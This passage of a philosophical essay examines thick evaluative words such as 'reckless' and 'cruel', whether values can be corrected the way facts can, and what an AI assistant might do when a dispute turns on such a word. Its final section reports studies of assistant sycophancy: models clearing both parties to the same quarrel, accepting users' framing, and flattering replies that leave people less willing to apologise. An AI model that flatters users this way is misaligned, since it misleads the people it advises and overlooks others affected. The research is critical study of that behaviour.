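A separabilist will say that "cruel" requires more evaluations than "reckless". To apply "reckless" to the crossing, people mainly have to judge what it is worth, since they already agree that death is bad. To apply "cruel" to the letter, they have to judge which of its effects on the father are bad, how bad each one is, and how much his daughter should care. But a separabilist thinks they can make all of these judgements with thin concepts, so they can argue about them without mentioning cruelty. For example, if a nurse with no stake in the quarrel should try to spare the father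 his shame, then the shame is bad for him, whatever anyone thinks of the letter.

An inseparabilist will reply that we notice that a particular hurt matters because we already see that it would be cruel to inflict it. We do not first list the hurts and then check whether the daughter cares enough about them. Iris Murdoch, a British philosopher and novelist, held a similar view about moral concepts in general. *Reconceiving Murdochian Realism* (Mason 2023) quotes her as writing that taking the moral concept away does not leave "the same situation or the same facts". An inseparabilist can accept that the risk of drowning is easy to pick out without the word "reckless". But on this view, *t* is only a label for the point at which people begin to see recklessness, and nobody works it out from *W* and *L*.

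That is probably true of how people make up their minds. Elstein and Hurka can reply that what we notice first need not be what explains the rest. A reader may see at once that a sentence is cruel, and it may still be cruel because of the pain it causes and how little the writer cares. The question about the nurse supports them on the father's fear and shame. The taunt is harder for them, because it is hard to say what is wrong with "You taught me to manage without you", beyond the pain it causes, without using words like "spiteful" or "contemptuous", which are thick themselves.

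### Can someone correct a verdict just by looking again?

People sometimes change their minds about whether a thick word applies without learning anything new. The best-known example is from Murdoch's essay *The Idea of Perfection*, written for The Yale Review. A mother, M, thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but undignified, brusque and tiresomely juvenile. M has always behaved beautifully towards D, and Murdoch suggests imagining that D has since emigrated or died, so that nothing changes except M's thoughts. M suspects that she is snobbish and knows that she is jealous, so she tells herself, "Let me look again." Gradually she comes to see D as spontaneous rather than undignified, and as delightfully youthful.

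If M was wrong at first, closer attention seems to have corrected her. Jamieson stresses that M acquires no new information, and argues that our view of a person can become more faithful without our learning new facts. The daughter might have a similar experience if she left her letter in a drawer for a week, then reread it and found that a line she had thought frank was really a taunt.

An obvious objection, based on Hare's two-component analysis, is that only M's attitude has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* lists this analysis among the views that Murdoch rejected. On Hare's analysis, M has always known that D says what she likes and doesn't stand on ceremony, but M used to dislike this and now likes it. "Undignified" and "spontaneous" would then be a hostile and a friendly name for the same behaviour, and M would have had no mistake to correct. Murdoch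 admits that M might have changed her mind out of love for her son, or because she did not want to think of him as unfortunate, and that some people would say "she deludes herself". Murdoch stipulates, however, that in the case she is imagining, M is moved by love or justice.

One reply is that "undignified" and "spontaneous" describe different things. Someone who makes an insolent remark she has rehearsed may be undignified, but she is not being spontaneous. So M now believes something about D that could be false, and she could test it against her memories, for instance by asking whether D talked the same way to people she had no wish to impress or annoy. This reply helps Murdoch less than it seems to. If M had failed to notice that D's manner was unstudied, and would herself count that as relevant, Hare could agree that she corrected a mistake. He would still say that finding such a manner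 charming rather than a nuisance is a matter of attitude.

Jamieson also borrows a comparison from the philosopher Stanley Cavell. Some people see only a rabbit in the drawing that can also look like a duck. They don't need more information about the lines, but it may help if somebody tells them to see the ears as a bill. M could get similar help, as Murdoch says, though it would have to come from someone who knew D and whose way of describing people M could understand. But the drawing is as much a rabbit as a duck, so people who come to see the duck were not wrong about the rabbit, whereas Murdoch needs M to have been wrong about D.

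Murdoch's answer is that M is trying to see D "justly or lovingly", not just accurately. Mason takes Murdoch to mean that realism itself consists in doing justice to whatever one is looking at. If so, no test of M's new opinion could be free of ethics. A critic will object that Murdoch has built the verdict she wants into the test.

The complaint is fair if Murdoch has to convince someone with no moral views, but M already believes that jealousy and snobbery make people bad judges of others. By her own standards, she has a reason to distrust her first opinion, and also her second if it comes from fondness for her son. It is a little worrying that every fault M reconsiders turns into a charm. Her new opinion would be more convincing if she still found D rather noisy while coming to see her as spontaneous and youthful.

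Cavell thought the example showed only a woman overcoming her snobbery in one case. Jamieson replies that M also learns something general about the difference between being spontaneous and being undignified. If so, M's opinion of other people should change too. Greater affection for D would change her opinion of D alone, and a general mellowing would make her kinder to everybody. If she had learned to tell the two qualities apart better, she would probably also judge some people more harshly, and might find one or two of her friends less dignified than she had supposed.

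Closer attention can also blur the line between overlooking something and weighing it differently. The sailor may know he has a 2% chance of drowning and still never have imagined the telephone call to his mother. Suppose he does imagine it, and his threshold falls from 5% to 1%. He might say he had never really taken in what he was risking, but he might only have frightened himself. A film of a winter sunrise at sea could raise the threshold again just as quickly. Murdoch herself warned that people's ways of seeing can change for the worse. A better test would be to ask him again on a calm morning, when he can keep both the call and the sunrise in mind. If he still says 1%, he was probably wrong about the crossing by his own standards, even though nobody has told him anything new.

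## Do thick concepts show that values can be corrected as facts can?

A sailor who has forgotten the lifeboat crew may change his verdict when someone reminds him, because he already cares about them. A harder case is a sailor who has forgotten nothing, accepts that he has a 2% chance of drowning, and still thinks the crossing would justify a 5% risk. If his friends could show him that 5% is too high, as they could show him that he had misread a tide table, there would be little reason for the correction rule to treat his values differently from his beliefs.

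Putnam thinks entanglement makes this kind of correction possible. Others conclude from it that even factual corrections are never neutral, while defenders of the fact–value distinction think it is still usable. Economists have argued about these questions since the 1930s, when one of them proposed something very like the correction rule for his profession.

### Robbins and the neutral economist

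Robbins (1932), in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, held that science can settle disagreements about means but not about ends. He thought economic analysis should settle a dispute about what a change in interest rates will do, but that a dispute about whether it is moral to charge interest at all left "no room for argument" and was a case of "thy blood or mine" or of live and let live. He imagined a committee of Jeremy Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. They would probably never agree on the ethics of usury, but they might manage at least a majority report on the effects of state control of the discount rate, perhaps with Lenin dissenting.

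On this view, an economist can criticise a policy only as a means to somebody's end. A tariff on wheat is uneconomical if the aim is to satisfy consumers, because it makes them poorer. If the aim is to secure the food supply in case of war, the economist can object only that some other measure would do this at a lower cost. Under the correction rule, an assistant has much the same role in planning a voyage.

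Robbins gave facts a larger role than his talk of blood suggests. He thought many of the worst conflicts of his time arose because people had not noticed that their own aims clashed. The same people wanted low prices as consumers and security as producers. Some wanted both stable prices and stable exchange rates, which he said was impossible when conditions changed at different speeds in different countries. An economist could tell them that they had to choose, but not which aim to give up.

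Robbins's rule had large consequences because he classed so many claims as value judgements. In 1920 A. C. Pigou had argued that, other things being equal, moving money from the rich to the poor increases total welfare, since an extra pound matters less to someone who already has many. Robbins replied that no test can compare two people's satisfactions. If a man claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from an income as members of a lower caste, Robbins argued, we could be indignant but could not refute him.

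Many economists were hostile to the book at first. Scarantino argues in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* that many of them understood Robbins but doubted that economists could or should keep values out of their work. From 1939, the profession began to move towards Robbins's position, and economists looked for a standard of welfare that did not require comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. They settled on Pareto optimality. A situation is Pareto optimal if no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off.

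Putnam objects that this standard is very weak. The defeat of Nazi Germany would not count as an improvement under it, because Hitler ended up worse off. Putnam also doubts that the standard is neutral. If economists favour it because they think everyone's welfare matters equally, they are relying on a value judgement.

Putnam prefers Amartya Sen's approach, which assesses how well off people are by their "capabilities", meaning their freedom to achieve things they have reason to value. Sen points out that men in the Indian state of Kerala were more likely to reach old age than African American men, who had much higher incomes. Putnam says that nearly all the terms economists need for this work are entangled, including "well nourished", "premature mortality" and "self-respect".

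This is a good reason to let economists make value judgements, but it does not show that anyone could prove the man with the caste theory wrong. The Mises Review's *The Facts of Economic Life* (2002) similarly objects that even if a starving man values a thousand dollars more than Bill Gates does, we need a further ethical principle to conclude that anyone should take the money from Gates. Robbins had said the same about Pigou's argument.

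Putnam also blames the logical positivists for Robbins's view of ethics. But he says that Robbins was beginning to feel their influence by 1935, and the remarks about blood and about there being no room for argument were already in the 1932 edition. In that edition, Robbins cites the German sociologist Max Weber as his authority for separating facts from values. So the collapse of positivism does not by itself refute Robbins. Mongin (2018) argues against him more directly that neither the neutrality of science nor the gap between "is" and "ought" supports so complete a separation of economics from ethics.

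### Can we know that no fact would change a value?

Robbins assumed that people who disagree about the morality of charging interest would go on disagreeing whatever they learned about its effects. Sen (1967) questioned this assumption in passages of *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments* that Putnam quotes at length. Sen called a value judgement basic for a person if no conceivable change in their factual beliefs would lead them to revise it, and non-basic otherwise. For example, someone might say that a rise in national income means that the economic situation has improved, but take it back when asked to suppose that the poor have become poorer and the rich much richer, which makes the judgement non-basic. If there is no situation in which someone would think it justifiable to kill a human being, their opposition to killing is basic.

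When facts undermine a non-basic judgement, its defender may retreat to a more fundamental one. In Sen's example, someone says that the government should not let the money supply grow faster than national output, because that would cause inflation. If an economist refutes the theory behind this, the speaker may say instead that the government should do nothing that causes inflation. But that judgement may depend on beliefs about what inflation does, so facts could undermine it too.

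Nobody could be sure of having reached a basic judgement. We can show that a judgement is non-basic by finding one conceivable situation in which the person would withdraw it, but to show that it is basic we would have to check every conceivable situation, and there is no end to them. Asking the person does not help, because they have not considered every situation either. Sen concluded that some value judgements are "demonstrably non-basic", but that none is demonstrably basic.

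Suppose the sailor says that a 2% chance of death is worth accepting for a crossing like this, and we ask whether he would still say so if he had a small child. If he says no, that one answer shows that his judgement is non-basic. But if he says yes to that and to fifty more questions like it, he might still say no to the next. So nobody can know that a value is uncorrectable in the sense that no fact could ever change it, only that nobody has found such a fact yet.

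This is easy to overstate. The sailor has no small child, so he cannot be corrected by learning that he has one. A judgement can be non-basic even if nothing its holder ever learns changes it. People may also have basic values even if nobody can identify them for certain. As Putnam notes, a positivist could accept the distinction between basic and non-basic judgements, because facts would still correct a value only by correcting a belief on which it depends.

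A defender of Robbins could also write the facts into the judgement. "A 2% risk is worth it for a man without children" no longer depends on whether the sailor has any. If the judgement included every fact that mattered to the sailor, no further discovery could change it. But nobody could write out such a judgement in full, so in practice nobody could locate the defender's line between facts and ultimate values.

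Sen's test gives a clear result for judgements that use thick words. Anyone who understands "reckless" can think of facts that would make them stop calling the crossing reckless, such as a rescue vessel following the boat all the way. "The crossing is reckless" is therefore non-basic for every competent speaker, and it doesn't belong with values that no fact could change. The sailor's view that 5% is an acceptable risk might still be basic.

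### Do values answer to reasons?

Dewey, Putnam and McDowell all thought that people can improve their value judgements by reasoning. The argument from thick concepts runs roughly as follows.

1. People sometimes apply a thick word wrongly, and other people can give them reasons to change their minds.
2. In some of these cases nobody has made a mistake about the neutral facts, so the mistake is evaluative.
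3. So people can correct evaluative mistakes by giving reasons.

Putnam supports this with an objection to Sen's 1967 paper, which still followed Hare. Sen took the descriptive meaning of "barbarous" to be something like "having the features people usually associate with barbarity". Putnam replies that it would then be contradictory to say that people usually apply the word wrongly. Yet Socrates could say without contradiction that people ordinarily confuse courage with rashness, and a reformer could say that most people fail to see that capital punishment is barbarous. When most Europeans came to agree with the reformers, a positivist would have had to say that the word's meaning had changed. Putnam thinks we need ethical insight to see that we have been misapplying such a word.

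He is surely right that the reformers were not just arguing about what a word means. But the Europeans who changed their minds may have learned about wrongful executions, and so corrected a factual mistake, or they may simply have become more squeamish. The second step of the argument requires cases in which people corrected an evaluation, and a change of mind alone does not show that they did.

In *Projection and Truth in Ethics*, McDowell (1988) argues that to earn the right to call ethical judgements true, we also need an idea of reasons rich enough to distinguish improving people's ethical views from merely manipulating them. Telling the sailor about the lifeboat crew gives him a reason to stay at home. Playing him a recording of a drowning man might keep him at home too, but only by frightening him.

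McDowell thinks we can use our evaluative concepts to draw this distinction, and he compares ethics with humour. If nobody can say what amusement is without mentioning that people find things funny, then we could not explain funniness as something an independent feeling projects on to the world. But people with a sense of humour could still work out what is really funny, and judge from this whose sense of humour is better.

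That seems possible for people whose senses of humour are fairly similar. When they differ a lot, each person can judge, from their own point of view, that the other's sense of humour is worse. Faerna raised this objection to Putnam, using an example in which A calls the Israeli leader Ariel Sharon a cruel statesman. B admits that Sharon's policy towards the Palestinians is harsh and painful but denies that it is cruel. Reviewing every military order probably won't settle the matter, because A and B will describe each one with different thick words. If B finally agrees with A, Faerna thinks we can say only that B's evaluative point of view has switched, which is hard to distinguish from the persuasion Stevenson described.

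So entanglement alone does little to resolve moral disagreements, and inseparability may make them harder to resolve. If nobody can separate the evaluation in "cruel" from the description, A and B have fewer neutral descriptions to argue from. A separabilist can at least ask them how much suffering they think the policy's aims would justify.

Faerna thinks Dewey had a better answer than Putnam's. Dewey wanted to show that we can study values as scientifically as anything else, and said that propositions about valuations are about matters of fact, just as propositions about potatoes are. On his view, we evaluate something by asking how well it serves an end. We also have to examine the end, because once achieved, it will help or hinder whatever we do next. He thought people go wrong when they call one result an end in itself and ignore everything else their actions bring about.

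On this account, "cruel" describes one kind of bad fit between means and ends. A claims that the policy is harsher than it needs to be, and B claims that its harshness is necessary. They can investigate this together by looking at what the policy achieves and what other effects it has.

This is useful advice for the daughter. If she wants her father to stop calling, she can ask whether "You taught me to manage without you" would work better than a plainer sentence. If not, she has a reason to cut it, and she can see that without adopting anyone else's values. Dewey's view also makes Robbins's distinction between means and ends look less important. The sailor may treat the crossing as an end, but if he hopes it will cure his boredom, his friends can ask whether it will.

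Dewey's approach does not fully account for cruelty, however. A man who torments a dog because he enjoys its fear has found a means that suits his end perfectly, and he is clearly cruel. Dewey could reply that the man will become callous and lose his friends, but tormenting the dog would be cruel even if neither happened. It is cruel because of the dog's fear, and a man who gives that fear no weight may have made no mistake about means. Faerna leaves open whether Dewey's approach is acceptable.

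### Is any factual correction neutral?

Some people argue from entanglement that factual corrections are as partisan as moral ones. This is almost the opposite of concluding that values can be corrected as facts can.

1. To correct a factual error, one has to choose which facts to mention and which words to use.
2. These choices depend on an evaluative outlook.
3. So every factual correction carries an outlook, and none is neutral.

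Putnam agrees with Weber that a social scientist's values may determine which questions to ask but must not dictate the answers. But he adds that the terms historians and social scientists use to describe things are "invariably ethically colored". Even Robbins admitted at the end of his book that economics owes its significance to an ultimate valuation, namely that it is desirable to choose with knowledge. Anyone who corrects the sailor's weather forecast to help him decide relies on the same valuation.

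But a value can be someone's reason for stating a fact without being part of the fact, just as it can be a researcher's reason for choosing a topic. In Robbins's example, people who think it wrong to value pork and people who sell it can agree on how its price varies with supply and demand.

The choice of words is a more serious problem, but it does not affect every statement equally. In *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics*, Mongin imagines asking economists whether three claims are value judgements. He expects almost all of them to classify the claim that a more equal distribution of income is more just as a value judgement. Most would not classify the claim that, by a standard statistical measure, income is less unequally distributed than wealth in most countries as one. They would disagree about whether it is a value judgement to say that people with less than $5 a day live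 in poverty.

This pattern would be hard to explain if all description were equally evaluative. Mongin thinks that value judgements in economics are numerous and hard to spot, but he calls them inseparable from factual judgements in only some economic statements.

He also distinguishes what a sentence states from whether the speaker is making a judgement. An actor playing Hamlet makes the same statements as Hamlet would but does not judge anything. Economists can be in a similar position. So can a nephew who tells the daughter that her aunts call the letter undutiful, since he uses an evaluative word without evaluating the letter himself.

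True statements can mislead. Someone could tell the sailor about every solo sailor who had drowned in the North Sea and never mention those who arrived. But the sailor and his friends could agree that the successful crossings were missing and ask for them. A correction can be neutral between the two sides of a dispute even if it is not neutral between all possible outlooks. Neutral facts about the letter are harder to find, because its readers disagree about which of its effects on the father count as hurts.

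### Does a usable distinction survive?

Those who want to keep the fact–value distinction can accept that many judgements are mixed.

1. Some judgements are clearly factual and others are clearly evaluative, and the existence of mixed cases does not change this.
2. When people disagree about a mixed judgement, they can restate their disagreement in neutral and thin terms.
3. So we can still tell factual disagreements from evaluative ones.

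Putnam, who rejected only the dichotomy, does not object to the first step. He adds that the line would fall in somewhat different places depending on the test used for a value judgement, such as whether it contains words like "good" or whether it praises or blames somebody.

Pattanaik (2019) illustrates the fact–value distinction by comparing two societies. Suppose we know that people in one are healthier, freer and better educated than people in the other. We cannot conclude that the first society is better, even in some respects, unless we add that it is good for people to be healthy, free and educated. This addition is a value judgement, even though everyone may accept it and it may seem too obvious to state.

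The example also shows that the second step, restating a disagreement, can be difficult. "Healthier" and "freer" are themselves mixed words, so we would have to restate the supposedly factual part as well. This is easy for Sen's comparison between Kerala and the United States, because we don't have to call anyone deprived to count how many men reach a given age. Finding neutral words for self-respect would be much harder. If inseparabilists are right, people could also agree on all the neutral facts and all the thin judgements and still disagree about whether something was cruel.

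The sailor and his friends can still restate their disagreement in this way, even if the daughter and her aunts cannot, so there is still a usable distinction. But the distinction does not establish the correction rule, because someone who sorted every judgement perfectly by it would still not know which ones can be true or which ones people may correct.

### Error, proof and standing

The correction rule treats three questions as one: whether a judgement can be mistaken, whether anyone can show the person the mistake, and who is entitled to insist on correcting it. The rule is most natural if we assume that factual mistakes are real, that they can be demonstrated and that anyone may correct them, but that none of this is true of values.

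Even when a belief concerns a plain fact, there may be nobody who can prove whether it is true, or the person who can may not be entitled to do so. Suppose the sailor believes that his grandfather once made the same crossing alone, and no records or witnesses survive. The belief is true or false, but nobody can show him which. Or suppose the father has told his nurse in confidence that he writes to his daughter every week and burns the letters. The nurse could prove this to the daughter and might change her mind, but may not be entitled to tell her.

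With values, too, deciding whether they can be mistaken does not settle whether people can usefully argue about them. Even if Putnam is right and the sailor's 5% threshold is simply too high, his friends may have no argument that would convince him, for the reasons Faerna gives. If Putnam is wrong and no such threshold is true or false, they may still be able to show him that 5% conflicts with other things he cares about, and Sen's argument implies that they can never be sure they have tried everything.

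It also does not settle who is entitled to insist on a correction. In a passage Putnam quotes, Sen says that people weighing up what matters in their own lives need to reflect but do not need anyone else's agreement, whereas choosing weights for a social study of poverty requires public discussion and some kind of reasoned consensus. Similarly, it may be up to the sailor how much risk to take with his own life, but not how much to impose on a lifeboat crew. The crew can object to his plan in a way that a stranger on the quay cannot, whether or not there is a true answer about how much risk is too much. And if the daughter asks an old friend whether her letter is cruel, the friend is entitled to say yes without being able to prove it.

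Robbins moved too quickly from one of these questions to another. He thought no argument could settle a disagreement about ends, so economists should not pronounce on ends as economists. But he was happy for them to hold views on ethics, just as botanists may have views on the layout of gardens. This suggests an economist's standing to pronounce on ends depends partly on the role in which he speaks. If a minister asks only what a tariff will do, he may reasonably object to a lecture on whether it is just, even if the economist can prove everything in it.

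Thick concepts bear mostly on whether values can be mistaken. They also help a little in showing people their mistakes, since two people who both use "cruel" will usually agree on some clear cases and can argue from those. They do not settle who is entitled to press a correction, although people often use thick words to argue about it. The daughter might call a friend meddlesome for criticising her letter, and might later call another friend cowardly for saying nothing. A friend who decides to keep quiet, on the grounds that cruelty is a matter of values, still has to judge whether silence would be tactful or cowardly.

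## What can an AI assistant do when a dispute turns on a thick word?

An AI assistant that helps the daughter with her letter has only her side of the quarrel, and she describes it in words that favour her. She has already called the letter honest and denied that it is cruel. The assistant could question her description, but recent studies suggest that many assistants are too quick to agree with users.

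### Do assistants side with whoever is asking?

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured it by giving 11 language models 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other users vote on whether the writer behaved badly. Voters had found the writer at fault in all of these posts, but the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases on average. The researchers also tested the models on 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, including deceptive and irresponsible ones. When the models took a clear position, they endorsed the action 47% of the time.

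Reddit's voters can be wrong, though, and a model that disagrees with them may just apply different standards. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether models side with both parties to the same quarrel. They used GPT-4o to retell 1,591 posts from the other party's point of view, choosing posts whose writers the voters had cleared of blame. They reasoned that a model should clear only one of the two parties, whatever its standards. On average, the 11 models cleared both in 48% of pairs. The rates ranged from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama-3-8B, with GPT-5 at 22%.

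In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the test with newer models and 1,000 of the pairs. They also compared the programming interface researchers normally use with the chatbots the public uses. The table shows how often each model cleared both parties.

| Model | Programming interface | Consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
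| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

For three of the four models, the usual way of testing understates what ordinary users encounter. Klem and Peters suspect that companies instruct their chatbots to be warm and that this makes them more sycophantic, but they could not test this in their study. Companies have also released newer models since the researchers collected the chatbots' answers in the spring of 2026.

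The test probably counts some reasonable answers as sycophantic. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. Someone could reasonably think neither did anything very bad. But the models could answer only that the writer was or was not at fault, so a model that blamed nobody had to clear both. Another problem is that 52% of the retold stories had lost important details, according to *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026). Using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points, but the rate was still substantial.

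Klem and Peters also measured how often models accept the writer's framing, as an assistant would if it took "honest, not cruel" for granted. ChatGPT-5.3 did this in about 93% of its replies as a consumer chatbot and 63% through the programming interface. These figures are less reliable because GPT-4o labelled the replies. Among sampled replies on which two human raters agreed, the raters found accepted framing in 30% and GPT-4o in 52%.

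Flattery seems to affect what people do next. In one of two experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot set up either to take their side or not to. On seven-point scales, people with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated its replies as better. The effects were larger in the other experiment, in which 804 people imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel. Neither experiment included people who got no advice, so the results do not show whether flattery made people surer of themselves or criticism made them less sure.

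The flattering replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often than the other replies did. An assistant that flattered the daughter might therefore never ask how the letter will sound to her father.

### Four possible policies

Even an assistant that never flattered anyone would have to decide whose standards to use. Suppose the sailor has a 2% chance of drowning on a winter crossing, thinks the crossing is worth a 5% risk, and has no interest in going in summer. He asks whether the crossing is reckless. The daughter, whose letter says "You taught me to manage without you," asks whether it is cruel.

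| Policy | Answer to the sailor | Answer to the daughter |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the person's own standards | The risk is below the 5% he accepts, so by his standard the crossing is not reckless | She thinks it wrong to taunt a sick man, so by her standard that line should go |
| Apply the word as competent speakers do | Speakers disagree about a 2% risk | Most readers would find that line cruel |
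| Describe neutrally and leave the verdict to the person | About one such crossing in fifty ends in death, and a lifeboat could take hours to reach him | Her father can no longer read, so a nurse will read him the letter |
| Give a verdict and say which part rests on evaluation | It is reckless. The 2% comes from accident records, but that 2% is too much is a judgement | That line is cruel. That it will hurt him is a prediction, but that she owes him more care is a judgement |

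### Whose standards?

The sailor will run most of the risk, and he came for help with his own plans, so an assistant has good reason to judge the crossing by his standards. It can still correct a great deal by telling him that he has misread a chart, reminding him of the lifeboat crew, or pointing out that last week he called another man's safer trip reckless.

But if 5% is simply too high, it will never tell him so. It would also tell a daughter who gave her father's pain no weight that her letter was not cruel. The father's standards would not count, even though he is the one who will have to listen to the letter.

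An assistant that judged each person by their own standards could also tell both people in a quarrel that they did nothing wrong, which *ELEPHANT* counts as sycophancy. This policy still differs from flattery, because people often fail to meet their own standards. For example, a man who despises people for breaking promises may have broken one himself. The assistant could ask him what he would think of a friend who had done the same before commenting on his own case.

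Cheng, Yu and colleagues tested a similar change of viewpoint on the models by rewriting posts in the third person. When voters had blamed the writer, GPT-4o offered emotional validation 76 percentage points more often than people did, and the rewriting reduced the gap to 32 points. It improved consistency much less, only lowering the share of pairs in which GPT-4o cleared both parties from 40% to 35%.

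An assistant that judges people by their own standards can still influence the judgment, because it first has to work out what those standards are, often from a few messages. *Full-Stack Alignment* points out that after a long conversation it is hard to tell what users would have said unprompted from what they accepted at the assistant's suggestion. If an assistant remarks that the sailor seems to value freedom above safety, and he likes the idea, the standard it then applies is partly its own.

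Following common usage avoids this problem. The sailor asked whether the crossing is reckless, and he already knows what he thinks. An assistant that applies "cruel" as competent speakers do can also correct the daughter if she believes that true statements are never cruel, and it will give her and her father the same answer.

An assistant that applies thick words as most speakers do cannot correct mistakes that most speakers share. When hardly anyone thought caning was cruel, it would have told a worried mother that the teacher who caned her son was not cruel. It also handles objectionable concepts badly. If a daughter's aunts and their friends call her letter undutiful, the assistant will call it undutiful too, and she will hear a reproach that she may have good reason to reject. The assistant could add that people who use the word assume a duty she denies.

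Following usage gives influence to the majority, or to whichever group the assistant treats as the majority. The Reddit voters in these studies probably reflect American norms, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues acknowledge. If millions of people put such questions to the same assistant, they might come to apply "cruel" to the same cases, even those who would otherwise have argued about them.

### Does a neutral description leave out what matters?

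Neutral description follows the correction rule most closely, which is attractive if we trust a model's knowledge of the sea more than its moral judgement. It can also move a conversation past a loaded word. In an example from *ELEPHANT*, someone wrote that he felt he had a "psycho girlfriend", and GPT-5 suggested looking at specific behaviours instead of labels and asked what had been happening. That was sensible, since "psycho" gives almost no information about what she did.

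Some alignment researchers have hoped for a similar division of labour with much more powerful systems. In a proposal called "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), an AI would answer value-neutral questions about a plan, such as whether a diamond would still be on its pedestal afterwards. People would then use their own values to decide whether to go ahead. *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* argues against the underlying idea that an AI could learn our concepts without learning our values.

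An assistant following this policy would question neither the sailor's threshold nor the weight the daughter gives her father's pain. A more serious objection is that the description may leave out what matters in several ways.

The assistant has to choose which facts to mention, and it can choose well only if it has some idea of what makes a voyage reckless.

Some of what matters in a dispute may also have no neutral name. A daughter who tells her father "You taught me to manage without you" is saying that she learned from him to live without his help. That description is accurate, but nobody who read it would guess that the line might be a taunt. The assistant could say that many readers would feel taunted, but it would then be reporting an evaluation, even if not making one.

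An assistant that doesn't say whether a plan is wise can seem to approve of it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues note that when people say what they think and ask what to do next, offering suggestions without objecting can implicitly affirm their view. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example similar to the sailor's. After some bad falls and nearly being hit by a car, a longboarder asked how to become more fearless. A human adviser answered that fear was a valuable friend. GPT-4o offered strategies for rebuilding confidence without questioning whether the longboarder should become more fearless.

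An assistant can reduce some of these problems by including the facts that each side of a dispute thinks important and saying that it is leaving the verdict to the user. This would probably be enough for the crossing, where the most important facts are easy to state. It would not be enough for the letter, because the daughter could learn everything about her father's illness and still not notice how that one line sounds.

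The assistant's influence here is also hard to see, because people who hear only the facts it selected cannot tell what it left out. If it gave a verdict instead, they could disagree with it.

### Is it better to give a verdict and label it?

By giving a labelled verdict, the assistant answers the person's question and shows them where they could disagree, much as Alexandrova wants scientists to state the value judgements behind their claims about well-being. Only this one of the four policies lets the assistant tell the sailor that 5% is too high, or tell the daughter that she owes her father more care than most people think.

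The assistant may be wrong about this and give someone a mistaken belief they did not have before. It also has more influence than under the other policies. The experiments on flattery suggest that a short conversation can change how people see their own quarrels, and an assistant's verdict might do the same even if it were carefully labelled. Cheng, Lee and colleagues did not test labelled verdicts, so how much a label would help is unknown.

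Labelling is easy for the crossing but harder for the letter. Calling the line a taunt is neither a plain prediction about the father nor a separate judgement about what the daughter owes him. If inseparabilists are right, no exact label exists for it. The assistant could still say that someone who thinks the father deserves the remark will read it as a plain report, which may be all the daughter needs to make up her own mind.

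A labelled verdict seems the best answer to a direct question, mainly because the person can see the assistant's evaluation and reject it. But the assistant should probably begin with the person's own standards. If the sailor turns out to have forgotten the lifeboat crew, he may call the crossing reckless himself, without anyone telling him that his values are wrong. If he asks only for a route and a kit list, he has not asked for a verdict, but he still needs to know the odds. An assistant that left them out would be treating him as the longboarder was treated.

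### What do alignment researchers mean by "thick"?

Developers train assistants partly on people's choices between pairs of replies, and these choices may be one source of the flattery. In three collections of such choices about personal advice, Cheng, Yu and colleagues found that 38% of the preferred replies offered emotional validation, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. The difference is small, but training on many thousands of choices could magnify it.

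*Full-Stack Alignment* would treat this as a symptom of a more general problem with preferences. A preference ranks one option above another but does not record why. A man who puts his career before his family has the same ranking whether he is ambitious or giving in to pressure. Someone who prefers a flattering reply may both want good advice and enjoy the compliment, and the ranking cannot show which decided the choice. Written principles such as "be helpful" have a different fault, which is that they do not settle what helpfulness means when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam.

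Thick models of value are supposed to record what a list of preferences leaves out. Depending on the version, they represent what a value is for, how it supports other values, which social practices give it meaning, or what would count as an improvement on it. One version represents a value as a policy of attention, meaning the things a person looks for when making a choice that matters to them. A list of preferences would show only that the sailor ranks a January crossing above staying at home, while a policy of attention might show that he looks for chances to handle a boat alone and be out of reach of other people. An assistant could then ask whether a less dangerous winter trip would give him both.

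The most concrete evidence comes from a project by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, who had a language model interview people about questions such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants at first wanted it to tell her not to have one, citing the Bible. When the interviewer asked what they would pay attention to in advising her, they mentioned things like opportunities for her to talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person who moved from one such value to another would become wiser, and the researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph". In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

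This is good evidence that people will accept the procedure, but not yet that an assistant would give better advice by following the graph, because the method did not include turning the winning values into replies. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes the whole approach as "still mostly theoretical". It also proposes assistants that separate a user's passing wants from their lasting values. This would apply the person's own standards more carefully, but the paper leaves open how anyone could tell such help from subtle manipulation.

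The "thick" in these models only partly matches philosophers' use of the word. The paper cites the distinction between thick and thin concepts, but it also draws on anthropologists' thick description, which need not evaluate anything. Its main criticism is that rankings and slogans contain too little information about reasons and social context. But a model could contain plenty of that information about a thin concept like "good", and Williams's "treachery" is thick even on a placard with no explanation.

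These models contain thick concepts. People use words like "kind" and "compassionate" to explain what they attend to, and the comparisons between values depend on the word "wiser". The models also have to separate values from addictions, fads and political slogans, which requires someone to decide what is worth caring about.

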